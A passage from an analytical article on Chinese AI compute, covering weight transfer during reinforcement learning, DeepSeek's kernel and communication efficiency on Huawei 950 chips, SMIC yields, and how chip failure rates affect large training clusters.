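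During reinforcement learning, the chips that generate text also need new parameters after each update. Sending the 284 GB of an 8-bit V4-Flash takes about 11 seconds over a single 200-gigabit-per-second connection. So inference is harder during reinforcement learning than when serving a finished model, and a lab that can serve a model may still have trouble running inference for reinforcement learning.

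### Better software and slower chips

Software has improved the most. In late November 2026, according to 赵, DeepSeek updated its attention routine for the 950, which then used 98.5% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed when processing prompts and 86.1% when decoding. DeepSeek gives the corresponding speeds as 425 and 372 TFLOPS. The percentages and speeds are consistent, since both pairs imply a peak of about 432 TFLOPS, close to published figures for the chip. However, they cover only one routine and can't be used to estimate the MFU of a training run. DeepSeek's communication library also reached 90–95% of the links' physical limit on groups of 8 to 32 cards, a useful size for inference but very small for pretraining.

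Engineers have also sped up checkpoints and recovery, so failures waste less time, and have moved some of the training data out of the accelerators' limited memory. Programmers could work around the 910C's lack of FP8 support, but multiplying 8-bit floating-point numbers at full speed required new hardware.

The speed of each chip is harder to change. Chinese manufacturers have limited access to advanced chipmaking equipment, and in 2025 Blablová and Rahman put the share of usable chips at China's SMIC below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. A lab needs about 46,000 950DTs, at 486 TFLOPS each, to match the 16-bit peak of 10,000 B200s. If each chip failed once every 80,000 hours, a training run would stop every 1.7 hours on the larger cluster and every eight hours on the smaller one. If the run saved its progress every 30 minutes and took 30 minutes to restart, it would lose about a third of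 its time on the larger cluster, compared with 9% on the smaller one. An inference service would divide the 46,000 chips into more groups, and a failure would interrupt only one of them.
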